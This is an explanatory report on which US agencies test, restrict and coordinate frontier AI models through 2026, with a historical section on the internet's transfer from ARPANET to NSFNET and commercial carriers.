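# When and how frontier AI oversight might move between security and civilian agencies

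## What does it mean to move oversight between security and civilian agencies?

When a technology is both a product and a weapon, a government that wants to control it has to decide which agencies should test, restrict and license it. In the United States, the choice is usually between security agencies and civilian ones such as the Commerce Department. The security agencies include the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Since the 1940s, American governments have removed atomic energy, the main network of the early internet, and exports of encryption and commercial satellites from military control or military rules. Congress later reversed the change for satellite exports. The government also stopped degrading the satellite navigation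 signal that civilians receive.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, has reopened the question. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Such a model can help a hospital find the holes in its own systems, or help a criminal find the same holes. In its critical account *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, traces President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI to that announcement.

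### Dual use, and who counts as civilian

A technology of this sort is usually called dual-use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* legally defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. Read literally, that covers many ordinary tools. The hard cases are those where the military use is serious enough for a security agency to want control and the civil use is valuable enough for others to resent that control.

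President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity provides a workable official line between security and civilian agencies. It counts as civilian every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community, which leaves those as the security agencies. By statute, the intelligence community includes the CIA and the NSA, and also intelligence units inside the Energy Department, the State Department and the FBI, so the line runs through some departments as well as between them. (Both texts are on govinfo, the government's publishing site.) The rest of the Energy Department is civilian, even though its laboratories design nuclear weapons. So is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. A civilian agency may do secret and military work, so moving oversight of a technology to one does not by itself make that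 oversight open.

### Five functions

Oversight of a technology has at least five functions, and a government can move any one of them without moving the others.

- Testing is finding out what the technology can do. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a Commerce Department institute access to their models for this purpose, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the institute's parent body.) The institute gained no power to block a release.
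- Setting rules is deciding what developers, operators or users must do. Under Biden's 2021 order this function sits on both sides at once for computer security: CISA has authority over civilian networks, and the Defense Secretary sets the requirements for national security systems.
- Deciding on release or export is saying yes or no to a particular product. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and so forced them off the market, ten days after Trump had given a different task, that of identifying models with dangerous hacking ability, to the director of the NSA.
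- Operating a system is running it from day to day. The Air Force went on flying the GPS satellites after civilians gained access to a more accurate signal in 2000.
- Holding secrets is controlling who may know the sensitive details. Officials now keep their cyber tests of AI models classified, while companies go on selling the models that those tests measure.

When one agency is reported to have "taken over" a technology, often only a single function has moved. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is an example. According to its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA jointly develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The NSA director alone then determines which models cross the threshold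 and become "covered frontier models", after consulting several other officials. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and a separate clause prevents the section from being read as authority for a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's law firm note *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the group of agencies as led by the NSA. That is a fair guess about influence, but the order gives the NSA director the final designation without making the NSA the formal chair over the Treasury and CISA.

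### Secrecy and the export lists

These arrangements depend largely on two bodies of law. One is classification, the system by which the government keeps its information secret. Congress has legislated on parts of it, including a separate statute for atomic weapons data, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The Obama administration's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets three levels based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The president, the vice president, and agency heads and other officials designated by the president may make the initial decision to classify information, and they may delegate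 that power.

Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced or commissioned it, or controls it. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. As the order is written, officials can classify what their own testers learn about a company's AI model, but they cannot classify the company's own knowledge of that model merely because it is dangerous.

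Export controls apply more easily to private property. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers arms. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods, software and technology. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists its ten categories, which range from nuclear items to spacecraft. Commerce has jurisdiction over any item that warrants control and is not under the exclusive control of another agency. The University of Washington's *Dual-Use* names those other agencies as the State Department, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An item removed from the Munitions List therefore tends to move to Commerce, where exporters may still need a licence, but from different officials who apply different criteria.

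So far, AI models fit this system badly. The Biden administration planned a rule adding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the Commerce list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A Harvard Law Review blog essay concludes that Commerce probably did not rely on the list when it restricted Anthropic's models.

### Four kinds of change

People say a technology "went civilian" to describe very different events. For the internet, it meant a change of operator. A network funded by the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, replaced the Defense Department's research network, and commercial networks later replaced that one.

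The military kept operating GPS after the government lifted a restriction on the civilian signal. Until May 2000 the Defense Department deliberately degraded that signal, a practice known as Selective Availability. President Clinton ended it, and civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to 10 metres or better, as Ramon Lopez reported for FlightGlobal at the time. The Air Force operated the satellites before and after the decision, and the Defense Department kept permission to degrade the signal again in particular regions. The United States has never handed GPS to a civilian agency; the Space Force runs it today. In 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites without the degrading feature, according to the official GPS site's *Selective Availability*. The government thus gave up the power to restrict the signal in that way without transferring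 it to anyone else.

Encryption and commercial satellites moved from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, which changed the legal jurisdiction over them but not the products or the companies that made them. Both departments are civilian, but the move counts as a loosening of security control because the Munitions List treats an item as a weapon and because the NSA advised State on encryption exports.

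Moving atomic energy from military to civilian control required a new institution. Congress created a civilian commission, and in 1947 the Army gave it the laboratories, factories and secrets of the wartime bomb project.

A later government can undo some of these changes far more easily than others. A president can often move an item between export lists by order, and could have turned GPS degradation back on until satellites without the feature replaced the old ones. Abolishing a commission takes an act of Congress, and by then the commission has staff, buildings and supporters in Congress.

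### Four conditions that bear on timing

Explanations of why a government lets go of a technology, or takes hold of it, tend to come back to the same few conditions.

Verification capacity is an overseer's ability to determine for itself what a technology can do and whether people are following the rules on it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the federal highway safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes its measurements. The agency therefore does not have to rely on manufacturers' claims. An agency without that ability can have a great deal of legal authority and still depend on the firms it oversees.

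A technology reaches commercial maturity when private firms can supply and sustain it without the government as main funder or customer. For example, a town may pay a company to run a bus until enough people ride it for fares to cover the costs. If the town stops paying before then, the service disappears.

A substitute control is a narrower safeguard that lets a government drop a broad restriction. For GPS, the substitute was regional denial, which blocks the signal only in a chosen area. The Defense Department was developing precise jamming when Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals. By March 2003, the government stated in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* that it could block hostile use in a theatre of operations without disturbing civilians elsewhere.

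Availability elsewhere is the extent to which others can get the restricted capability from another source. A restriction achieves little if they can get it easily. American export law calls this "foreign availability", and the test is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The item must in fact be obtainable from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in enough quantity to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China or Russia, enough quantity means enough to meet that country's military needs. Comparable quality includes function, performance and service life, and would be the difficult part of the test for any technology that improves from month to month.

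Even if a product passes the test, the president may keep it under control on national security grounds, but must then press the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. The same regulation exempts from mandatory review the encryption products that moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list under a November 1996 order. Their exporters could still argue that foreigners sold equivalent software, but the Commerce Department did not have to rule on the point.

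### Why AI runs the other way

In most of the older cases, the military paid for the technology or had it first, and the argument was about when to give up control. Private companies, by contrast, built frontier AI models and sold them to the public, and a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute, was the first American agency with formal agreements to test them. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, in a reform that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as pro-innovation. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, with the acronym CAISSI. The first notable transfer was towards the security side, when Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA director the power of designation. Ropes & Gray noted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

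The reversal means the government has no network, reactor or satellite fleet to hand over, because the companies operate the models themselves. The function that mattered most for the internet is therefore barely at issue, and the dispute is over the other four. The reversal also means the NSA has to learn about a new AI model from the company that trained it or by testing it, whereas the Army knew more about atomic bombs in 1946 than any civilian office did.

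The president's own staff can also take functions from either security or civilian agencies, which the division between the two tends to hide. The Defense Department needed White House approval before it could degrade GPS again in any region. Under the 2026 order, the NSA director must consult two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology assistant, before designating a model. White House involvement has gone further on the civilian side. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House connection was informal. Critics quoted in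 the same story feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, so a list of formal transfers would not include this shift.

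## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States, and how has that changed?

The testing centre that the White House has been bringing closer to itself began as an office with little basis in law. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023, after President Biden's October executive order on AI. Congress gave it no power over companies, so it depended on their consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that let the institute examine their major new models before and after public release. These agreements gave a civilian agency a role in testing, which in the United States had been left to the companies.

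Security agencies at first joined this work as members of a taskforce led by Commerce. On 20 November 2024 the institute formed and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop test methods together and to run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each agency kept its own powers. NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out the National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden had signed the month before.

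On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, but none of its functions moved to another agency. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department's task list, reproduced by the science-policy organisation SSTI, made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing and called for it to sign voluntary agreements with developers. Commerce also put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. That left open who would run the classified evaluations, which the White House assigned to other agencies a year later.

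### Spring 2026: Mythos and a contested draft

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 drew in officials who had previously had little to do with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. Before the release, he and Vice President JD Vance had questioned the chief executives of AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes both episodes in its June guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

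At about the same time, according to the account Reuters relayed in October, Lutnick invited Kratsios, the White House science chief, and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI jointly with Commerce. If that account is right, Commerce began sharing control of its testing centre at its secretary's invitation, without a published order.

Meanwhile, CAISI's reach grew in early May when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, considered the existing arrangement nearly enough. It argued that developers could show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, without Congress passing a law.

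By then the White House was drafting an executive order that relied on other agencies. Cairncross's office reportedly wrote much of it, according to Horizon, while the cyber staff of the National Security Council, the president's usual forum for security policy, had no central part. CAISI had the agreements with developers and experience testing their models, while the NSA had some of the government's deepest hacking expertise. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued for leaving evaluation with a civilian agency, but some of CAISI's work was reportedly already moving to the NSA.

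The May draft of Trump's AI executive order would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before wider release, but the signed order allows up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Trump put off signing the May draft because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly pressed for the delay.

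The first draft of the order, which Politico obtained, gave the Commerce Secretary a part in developing the classified tests but did not name the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The final version names NIST, though in a minor place, where the secretary acts "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) noted the addition.

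### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section covers frontier models and sets out most of the division of labour. The Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work and had 60 days to do it. They must consult the Commerce Secretary (through NIST), the president's science assistant and the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director).

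Under the order's wording, NIST only advises on the test, and the three lead departments decide what to write. NIST's centre already had testing agreements with the main developers. Some news accounts described a larger role for NIST under the order. Washington Technology listed it among the bodies that would establish the evaluation process, and Tom's Hardware described it as building the benchmark alongside the NSA and CISA.

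That test is a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning hacking. The order does not cover whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons, and CAISI kept its unclassified work on those risks.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also work out the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order then provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The determination could be the choice of threshold, but many commentators have taken it to mean the designation of each individual model, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* does. On either reading, the NSA director makes the final decision. At this stage the director must consult several other officials, but need not consult anyone from Commerce.

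Developers may not learn the outcome, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology, objected that the NSA would apply a benchmark that companies could neither see nor contest. His objection is strongest for models already on sale, because the NSA cannot test an unreleased model unless somebody gives it access.

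For developers that take part, the 30 days of government access end with the planned release to "other trusted partners", the first outside companies to get the model. This may be well before the public gets it. Developers may also work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

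The section ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement, and the legal site Just Security argued that the courts would have quickly blocked one imposed without that backing. The disclaimer applies only to its own section and left the government's existing powers under other laws intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

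### What NSPM-11 gave the NSA

On 5 June Trump signed a companion document for the security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It governs the use of AI in defence and intelligence, so it does not regulate commercial models as such. But it gives the NSA several tasks that bring the agency into regular contact with the companies that build those models. Most of the tasks are due within 120 days, by 3 October.

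The NSA's AI Security Center, the Secretaries of War and Energy, and the Director of National Intelligence must partner with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. One threat named in the memorandum is malicious distillation, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The partners may run joint red-team exercises, vet staff and strengthen data centre security.

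The NSA also helps write the rules for the government's own systems. The War Department, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The NSA director must work with the same two officials to write a strategy that sets baseline security practices. The science assistant and the National Cyber Director review both documents before publication, so the White House has a check on the NSA's work that Commerce does not.

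Trump addressed the memorandum, NSPM-11, to fifteen officials, none of them from Commerce. It rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum-25, the directive that NIST had cited as the basis for the TRAINS taskforce. A month earlier, NIST had reported that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies. NSPM-11 does not abolish or mention the taskforce, so the NSA and the Energy Department may remain members, but Commerce no longer has that presidential directive to support its role as chair.

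The memorandum requires security agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or alter an AI system they depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense read these clauses as aimed at Anthropic, which had tried to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models. The waivers left room for the NSA to keep using Mythos, the model that had prompted the order. The NSA also had the power to designate models as dangerous.

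### June 2026: export controls and a request

On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic needed U.S. government approval before any foreign national used either model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China without first making a rule. The legal site Lawfare identified the Anthropic case as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

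The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it amounted to a blanket ban, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains. A company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a mass-market product, and some of the Anthropic employees who had built the models were foreigners. The article gives two explanations for the letter. Some people blamed Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission, which would make the letter an ordinary, if abrupt, use of export law. Others saw it as part of the administration's continuing quarrel with Anthropic over military use, in which case Commerce was using a security power to punish a supplier.

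The legal argument for the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the rule fits poorly here. A model's dangerous answers do not exist until a user requests them, so access to the model is at most potential access to those answers, and the Commerce Department's export-control office has said that potential access does not count as release.

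No court settled the point, because Commerce backed down within three weeks. Lutnick first allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presents that decision as one in a series of reversals.

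The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, took the most forceful action on AI in June 2026, and the only one that took a model off the market. It is therefore too simple to say that oversight of AI passed from civilian to intelligence agencies that month. Commerce's testers had lost influence under the order of 2 June, but its secretary, Lutnick, gained a great deal by using other departmental powers. By the middle of the month, Axios described him as one of the people running the administration's AI policy. He was also leading talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit about widening access to advanced models.

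OpenAI's next release involved no legal instrument that the government has made public. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This resembles the executive order's provision on choosing trusted partners, except that the government had not yet finished the framework for companies to volunteer. The company's agreement to a request was enough to give officials a temporary say in who could use a commercial product.

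*What Should Be Done*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional whose author disclaims speaking for OpenAI, treated the two cases as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. Such a system does seem to have emerged, but it is doubtful that the order caused it. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export law, which it could have done without the order, and OpenAI gave way to pressure. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested more cautiously that the action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

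### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework early that month but declined to publish it. The Center counted its completion as the last step the order required. The text would show what companies agree to when they volunteer, and therefore how far the system differs from a licence. Without it, outsiders have to judge that difference from the June cases.

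In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain has its own testing institute. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

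Deciding which models to cover is technically difficult, and secrecy makes it harder. A regulator can select models by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure in advance. However, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that a company can use further training to greatly change what a model can do, with very little computing power. The article recommends treating any trigger, whether a published number or a classified score, as a first screen, and then checking for dangerous abilities and later changes to the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the American framework does this.

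Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing. The June cases support the term, since in both of them a company withheld a model from some or all of its customers because officials wanted it to. A licensing system would normally also have published criteria, an official who grants or refuses permission, and a way to appeal. If the framework has any of these, the government has not disclosed them.

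### Autumn 2026

In September Trump began to call AI "super intelligence", a term researchers had long used for machines far more capable than people. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the change on 23 September as an attempted rebranding. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted the term by 18 November, although some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate.

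CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) during this campaign, probably in late September or early October. NIST last revised its general AI topic page, *Super intelligence*, on 30 September, and Reuters was using the new name on 12 October.

According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre keeps the voluntary agreements and the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to evaluate foreign systems. Its listed work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. As in 2025, the renaming did not by itself move any function to another agency.

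On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, the industry would in effect police its own development of the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If the accord sets any rules, it leaves them to the companies rather than to a civilian or military agency.

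On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The director oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. The force's other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Bessent are also members. The group reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

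An intelligence official thus became the government's AI coordinator, leading a group made up largely of civilian officials. Trump set up the group in a social media post, giving it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America's lead and protect Americans' interests. He also asked it to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, which is unusual work for the head of the intelligence agencies. The announcement did not transfer the NSA's power to designate models or Commerce's power over exports, so Clayton's influence will depend mostly on access to the president.

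A week later Reuters relayed the report that three CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

### Who holds each function now

The table below shows who was responsible for frontier AI in the federal government as of early December 2026. Testing has three rows because different agencies run the classified, unclassified and internal government work.

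| Function | Who holds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber testing of AI models | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA write the benchmark, and the NSA director decides what counts as a covered frontier model | Executive Order 14409 |
| Unclassified testing of AI models | CAISSI, in Commerce, reportedly with two White House officials as joint managers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Test methods for AI that security agencies use | The Department of War, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | NSPM-11 |
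| Setting rules for developers | No single agency; companies follow their own pledge and, if they volunteer, the framework | The September accord and the unpublished framework |
| Deciding on release or export | The companies, unless Commerce imposes export controls or officials press for a limited release | Export Administration Regulations; informal requests |
| Operating the models | The companies, and agencies for the systems they run themselves | Private ownership; government contracts |
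| Holding secrets | The government keeps the benchmark and the framework; the companies keep the weights of their closed models | Classification; the administration's refusal to publish; trade secrecy |
| Coordinating federal policy | The Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence | Presidential announcement of 4 October |

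## How did the internet pass from the Defense Department to commercial networks?

The American government ran or paid for the internet's main network for a quarter of a century. The Defense Department started the first such network in 1969, and commercial carriers replaced the National Science Foundation's successor to it on 30 April 1995. The government kept final authority over the internet's names and addresses until October 2016. It had to find someone to take over the network, whereas companies already run frontier AI models themselves.

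### The military takes its own network

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for the first network, the ARPANET. Accounts of its purpose differ. *NSFNET* (Frazer 1995), the official history of the civilian backbone that followed, repeats the popular explanation that ARPA wanted communications that would survive a nuclear attack. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (Kesan and Shah 2001), which relies on Janet Abbate's history *Inventing the Internet* (1999), gives the plainer reason that ARPA's contractors used different makes of computer and could not easily communicate. If the second account is right, the ARPANET was mainly a convenience for researchers, which would have made it easier for the military to give up.

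ARPA limited the ARPANET to official government business, so in 1975 a separate network, Telenet, opened for commercial customers. Most universities also lacked access. In 1979, only 15 of the ARPANET's 61 sites were at the 120 universities with computer science departments. The National Science Foundation responded by funding CSNET, a network for computer scientists, on condition that it become self-supporting. CSNET charged industrial laboratories $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less, and it did meet that condition.

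By the early 1980s the ARPANET's military users needed a dependable service that outsiders could not enter, while its researchers wanted to connect new sites and experiment. In 1983 the Defense Communications Agency, which operated the ARPANET, moved the military sites to MILNET, a separate network for unclassified traffic. MILNET took 68 of the 113 nodes and left 45 for research. Gateways still carried email between the two networks, and the military could close them in an emergency. That year the ARPANET also adopted TCP/IP, an open set of rules for passing data between different kinds of networks, which allowed networks with different owners to connect.

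The Defense Department never handed the ARPANET itself to a civilian agency. In 1985 the National Science Foundation gave DARPA $4 million to connect 40 more universities, but the Defense Communications Agency took until 1990 to finish connecting them. By then the foundation had a much faster network of its own. Stephen Wolff, who directed the foundation's networking division, told Frazer that engineers installed and removed some of the new ARPANET equipment in the same week. DARPA shut down the ARPANET in 1990 because its users could move to a better network.

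### A civilian backbone with a rule against commerce

The foundation's network, NSFNET, opened in 1986 and linked five supercomputer centres and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. For a while the military and civilian efforts overlapped. *The NSFNET Backbone Network* (Mills and Braun, 1987) acknowledged money from both DARPA and the foundation, and some of the sites it described were also on the ARPANET. Dennis Jennings, the programme's first director, chose TCP/IP partly because the ARPANET already used it, and ARPA let the foundation's traffic cross its network. The foundation could therefore build on a military design without taking over any military equipment.

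Users overloaded the first backbone within a year, and the foundation invited bids for a faster one. It found three bids technically acceptable, at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million, and chose the lowest. That bid came from Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, with the computer company IBM and the telephone company MCI as partners. It was low because IBM had promised $10 million in equipment and services, the state of Michigan $5 million, and MCI a discount on its lines. The foundation eventually paid $57.9 million over seven and a half years. IBM and MCI also contributed a great deal, hoping to learn the networking business.

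The foundation also paid for the regional networks below the backbone. More than a dozen appeared from 1986 onwards, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Information Future* (1994), and each connected the universities in its part of the country.

The "acceptable use policy" required traffic on the backbone to support research and education. The legal database Lexis, for example, could serve law students over NSFNET but not the lawyers at Apple. The foundation made some exceptions from 1988, when it let MCI's commercial email service connect for "experimental use". It also encouraged the regional networks to sign up companies, since more customers would lower costs for everyone, but those companies could not send ordinary business traffic across the backbone. Ellen Hoffman, a manager at Merit, illustrated the problem by asking whether the state would have to build a second network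 just for Ford if the car maker wanted to join the Michigan network.

Foundation officials understood that the rule would push companies to build their own backbones, and it did. In 1989 two founders of New York's regional network set up a commercial one, Performance Systems International (PSI). In February 1991 PSI and two other carriers, CERFnet and UUNET, agreed to exchange traffic at a Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX), where the foundation's rule did not apply.

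### Who could sell access

The contractors also wanted to sell commercial service. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. ANS used one set of lines and switches for what were nominally two networks. NSFNET carried research traffic under the foundation's rule, and ANSnet carried whatever paying customers sent. In May 1991 ANS added a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell commercial connections.

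Wolff had agreed to allow commercial customers in a letter of 10 September 1990, a week before the partners announced ANS. Neither side made this public, and competitors learned of it almost a year later, when one of them asked the foundation for its agreements with ANS.

The three CIX carriers could reach each other's customers but had no commercial access to sites on NSFNET. In late 1991 they asked ANS to connect to their exchange, and ANS refused the standard terms. On 12 March 1992 the House Subcommittee on Science took up the dispute in a hearing, *Management of NSF Network* (1992), with testimony from the National Science Foundation and its critics. William Schrader, the head of PSI, compared the foundation's agreement with ANS to "giving a federal park to K-mart". Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX, objected that the foundation had made important decisions without asking the public or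 the other carriers. ANS connected to the exchange provisionally that June.

Representative Rick Boucher then introduced a bill to remove the acceptable use policy, and Congress passed an amended version as a section of the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of October 1992. The act let the foundation support networks that carried other traffic, provided that this made them more useful for research and education. Companies had less need to worry about what they sent over the backbone, though the act did not privatise it.

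The figures below show how quickly demand for connections grew. Most come from Frazer, who counts networks of every kind connected to NSFNET, so they don't measure commercial carriers' sales. The 1993 figure is the foundation's count for the whole internet.

| Date | Networks connected | Monthly traffic on NSFNET | The commercial side |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | 170 to 217 (Frazer gives both) | 152 million packets | A few email firms begin to get experimental access |
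| Late 1991 | Over 3,500 | | Three carriers run CIX; ANS CO+RE has its first customer |
| September 1992 | Over 6,000, a third of them abroad | 19 billion packets | ANS has joined CIX provisionally |
| May 1993 | Over 10,000 (whole internet) | | The foundation designs a network of competing carriers |
| April 1995 | 50,766, of which 28,470 in the United States | 86 billion packets at its peak | Commercial carriers replace the backbone |

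### How the foundation replaced its own network

Politicians of both parties had long expected private companies to take over the network. A 1989 Senate bill by Al Gore would have phased out the government's network once commercial ones could meet researchers' needs, but nobody defined that point. A White House plan of the same year assigned the foundation to run the network but made no agency responsible for moving it to the private sector.

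The foundation therefore worked out the details in a series of meetings. It invited about 30 people to the first, at Harvard in March 1990. A second, in November, was open to the public for a fee of roughly $750 to $1,500. At the first meeting, Wolff proposed paying network users instead of the networks themselves, so that universities would become customers and carriers would compete for them. The final design was based on this idea.

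In June 1992, the National Science Foundation (1992) circulated a draft for comment that proposed a single organisation to manage both the exchange points and the routing of traffic. It received more than 240 pages of comments, many from firms worried that a few companies would win all the work. The final version, the National Science Foundation's *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers* (1993), divided the work into four projects budgeted at about $18 million a year in total.

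Network access points were high-speed switches where networks could exchange traffic. The foundation gave priority to sites in California, Chicago and New York. It did not limit traffic there to research, so two commercial carriers could exchange business data without breaking the policy of any third network at the same point.

The routing arbiter kept a public database of which networks could be reached by which paths. Carriers could choose whether to use it. The old contractor had both run the backbone and decided how traffic was routed, which gave it power over its rivals. To remove that power, the foundation barred the operator of its new research network from also being the arbiter.

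That research network, the very high speed backbone (vBNS), linked the supercomputer centres at 155 megabits per second or more, over three times the speed of the old backbone. It carried only traffic that supported research and education. So the foundation kept a network for work that commercial carriers could not yet handle and left ordinary traffic to them.

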